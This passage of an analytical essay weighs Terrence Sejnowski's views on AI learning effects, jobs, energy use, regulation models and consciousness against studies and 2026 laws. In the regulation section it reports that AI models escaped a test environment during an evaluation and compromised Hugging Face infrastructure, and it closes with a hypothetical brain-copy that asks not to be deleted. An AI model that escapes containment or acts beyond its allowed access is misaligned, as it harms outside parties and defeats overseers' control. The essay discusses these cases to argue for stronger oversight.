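To judge whether AI makes people "smarter", we need to know what they can do without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested this with almost a thousand high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice than those without one, and students with a version that gave hints but withheld the answers scored 127% higher. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one, while those who had used the hint-giving version showed no such drop, but no significant gain either.

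The experiment supports Sejnowski's claim about people who are using the tool, but not the stronger idea that the tool leaves them better at mathematics. Sejnowski would probably accept the distinction, since he co-wrote "The Memory Paradox". Salazar-Gómez and Sarma (2025), in *AI in Education*, reach a similar conclusion about schools. They expect benefits from personal tutoring and automated feedback, but warn of superficial learning and weaker critical thinking if schools simply add AI to outdated teaching.

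When Bloomberg's hosts asked about employment, Sejnowski said "you won't lose your job, but your job's going to change". His remedy is training. He told CXOTalk that learning to use the new tools well takes perhaps 100 hours, and he recommended free online courses, including his own, to workers who cannot go back to college. He expected young people to have "no trouble whatsoever" finding work in the new industry.

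So far young people seem to have had the most trouble. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analyzed American payroll records. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Other causes, such as higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology, may have contributed. Sejnowski limited his promise in the CXOTalk interview to "the short run".

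Hinton expects much worse. In November 2025 he told an audience at Georgetown University that people who lose their jobs to AI "won't have other jobs to go to" (Combs, 2025, *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*). If he is right, 100 hours of training will not help much, because machines would have the new skills too.

### Energy

Sejnowski told CXOTalk that AI uses gigawatts, far more than the brain, and that the rising cost "cannot continue". Besides the smaller models he expects businesses to adopt, he proposed neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of neurons. An ordinary digital chip drives its transistors fully on or fully off. Carver Mead of Caltech realised that transistors running near the bottom of their range could do rough multiplication and addition with far less power. Sejnowski expected such chips to make AI computing a hundred to a thousand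 times more efficient over the next ten years.

Even a hundredfold improvement in efficiency over ten years would leave total electricity use unchanged if computing grew by 58% a year, because 1.58¹⁰ is about 100. AI computing has recently grown faster than that, and cheaper computing encourages people to use more of it. Better chips would therefore slow the growth in electricity use but might not reverse it. The smaller models he argues for would reduce demand more directly, but only if companies used them instead of large ones.

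### Who should regulate, and on what model?

In May 2023 Sejnowski told Zhang that AI needed regulation and that models should pass "some approval process" before people release them into society. He wanted developers to test models repeatedly as the models grew. He compared this to the Food and Drug Administration, which he said tests food to make sure it isn't harmful.

The comparison fits medicines better than food. The FDA sets food standards and inspects factories, but companies can sell most foods without its approval. They do need approval to sell a new drug. A drug has a stated purpose and dose, so a trial can measure whether it works and what harm it does. A language model has many uses, from writing poems to writing computer viruses, and its maker can connect it to new tools the week after a test. An AI agency would have to decide which uses to examine and how much a model can change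 before it must be examined again.

Senators and witnesses at a hearing that month also cited the FDA, along with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as models for an AI agency, according to Reason. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency to license work "above a certain scale of capabilities", Brookings reported. Chapter 10 of Sejnowski's book, on regulation, covers the proposal for an FDA-like agency and the European Union's Digital Services Act, according to Irish Tech News, whose reviewer found the chapter brief. That act deals mainly with online platforms and what people post on them. On 24 November 2024, Sejnowski's newsletter published "How to Regulate AI?", subtitled "Balance Risks and Benefits".

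By then he had put more emphasis on self-regulation. When Bloomberg asked whether the world needed an international regulator, he replied that the people building AI should regulate it. He added that a government's job is to protect people and that "we'll see how that plays out". He had also told Zhang that if researchers did not regulate AI themselves, the government would do it for them. The two positions can fit together if developers write the technical rules and a government enforces them, but he did not say so. A commentator in Communications of the ACM objected that nobody would leave drug companies to regulate themselves.

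Speaking to Bloomberg, Sejnowski cited as a precedent for regulating AI the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where biologists agreed on rules for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The rules required stricter precautions for riskier experiments, from ordinary laboratory practice up to sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. Sejnowski said the aim was to ensure that "nothing gets out".

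Asilomar supports him less than he suggests. The biologists agreed in 1974 to postpone the most worrying experiments until they met, which is the sort of pause he rejects for AI. From 1976, the National Institutes of Health also made their rules a condition of its grants. In an article that Quartz described, Paul Berg, who led the conference, pointed out that most of the scientists in 1975 worked for public institutions and could speak openly, while most AI researchers work for private companies with an interest in the outcome. About 15% of the participants were from the media, so the public could follow the discussion.

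AI has also had its own Asilomar conference. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, held an invitation-only meeting there that produced a list of principles. The institute also organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the 2017 meeting copied the problematic parts of the original conference, in which experts largely controlled the debate about their own work. Sejnowski's version would give that control to an even narrower group.

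### His proposals and the laws of 2026

Sejnowski told Bloomberg that Britain had passed an AI Act that was about a hundred pages long and already obsolete, but he meant the European Union's Act. Lawmakers had proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, so he had reason to worry about the pace of lawmaking. In autumn 2025 the European Commission announced that it would revise the Act before all of it was in force, though The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) reports that observers attributed the decision to American pressure. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends sorting the past decade's policies into those that still apply to systems such as ChatGPT and those that need replacing, which is more useful than dismissing them all.

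| | Sejnowski, 2023–24 | European Union | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Judged by ability | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or by Commission decision | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties for companies earning over $500 million a year | Frontier models of companies earning over $500 million a year |
| Before release | Tests and approval | Developer tests the model and reduces risks | Developer publishes a safety framework | Developer publishes a safety framework |
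| After a serious incident | No specific rule | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |

The Californian law is SB 53 and New York's is the RAISE Act. None of the three systems requires a regulator to approve a general-purpose model before release, so Sejnowski's 2023 proposal is stricter on this point, though the laws go further on almost everything else. California protects employees who report dangers, New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and the EU can order a company to withdraw a model. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. The EU also bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to his idea of regulation by builders, since independent experts drafted it with contributions from the companies.

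The biggest disagreement concerns size. Sejnowski told Zhang that a limit should apply to "ability, not size", and that capping networks was as silly as forbidding people to be taller than six feet. European and Californian law use the amount of computing in training, which is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × weights × pieces of training text

where a piece is a word or part of one. A network with 100 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion pieces needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European line. With 20 trillion pieces, it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and falls under the stricter rules. Neither figure says directly what the model can do, and better methods keep producing more ability from less computing, so his criticism has become stronger with time.

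But these thresholds only determine who has to take extra care. A company also knows roughly how much computing it will use before it starts training a model, but it can measure ability only once the model exists. Sejnowski himself told Zhang that each increase in scale brings new abilities that nobody planned, which is a good argument for using size as an early warning and then testing for ability.

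### Rules that come after the harm

Sejnowski told Bloomberg that learning to control AI would take decades, as it had in aviation. The American government did not begin licensing pilots and certifying aircraft until 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers first flew. Society could tolerate that delay because each crash did limited harm, but rules written after the first accident come too late if the harm is irreversible.

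His approval process partly answers this objection, since it would apply before the public could use a model. But some harms can occur even earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI regulators about the incident. The institute mentions assessments that American state laws may not be equipped for such events, but it is wary of concluding from this case that the European rules are much better.

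The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants rules that take effect earlier. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* lists among his proposals basic safety requirements and removing systems that violate them from the market. In June 2026 he called for minimum standards that developers would have to meet before building the most advanced systems. Washington has also been considering pre-release testing. More than 60 allies of President Trump asked for testing and approval in May 2026, but Trump postponed signing an order on oversight, according to Fortune (2026). The article argues that regulators should look at how systems behave in use rather than at tests and design documents.

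Sejnowski told Bloomberg that the answer was to keep imagining what could go wrong and "put in precautions so that it can't happen". This works for dangers someone has thought of, but he worries most about those nobody has. Tests check for particular faults and will often miss others. Of his proposals, the containment he admired at Asilomar best addresses unknown dangers, because a sealed laboratory can hold an organism whose properties nobody understands yet. The July 2026 incident shows that an AI model is harder to contain, since it can search for a way out. This is a reason to strengthen containment during testing, which would mean regulating companies' internal work as well as their products.

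*AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers a different argument for Sejnowski's calm view of AI. It argues that society should build resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm, and that drastic measures against superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. Resilience is a sensible approach to fraud, errors and disinformation, but it helps less with a harm too large to recover from, and Sejnowski has no rule for that case either.

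### Consciousness and moral standing

In interviews, Sejnowski says that present-day models lack an inner life. He told CXOTalk that ChatGPT "goes blank" when a conversation stops. He told Zhang that a model can simulate emotions because it has read about them in novels, but has none of its own. When he described language models to Bloomberg as empathetic, he was presumably talking about what they write.

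Sejnowski thinks both gaps are temporary. He told Zhang that engineers could add emotion and that this would be easier than language had been, and he expects models to acquire self-generated thought eventually. If these gaps are why he thinks a chatbot has no experiences, he would have to reconsider once engineers had closed them. The lack of self-generated thought is also a weak reason in itself, because a programmer can keep a model running between conversations with a simple loop, and few people would think that this alone made it conscious.

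The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that nobody knows whether AI could be conscious. Some systems are beginning to resemble designs that many scientists associate with consciousness, but experience might require biological processes that no chip can reproduce. Sejnowski discussed whether machines could become self-aware, and whether they should have rights, in his interview with Closer To Truth. The rules he proposed to Zhang and Bloomberg protect people from AI and do not cover the treatment of AI systems.

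The question would become urgent if one of Sejnowski's own ideas were realized. He suggests in the book that a network trained on recordings of one person's brain could become an "immortal generative version of that individual". As proof of principle, he cites Pao's work on flies and fish larvae, but these have about 100,000 neurons and a human brain has some 86 billion, so such a copy is a distant prospect. If one asked its owner not to delete it, the fact that it goes blank between conversations would not be a good enough reason to refuse.
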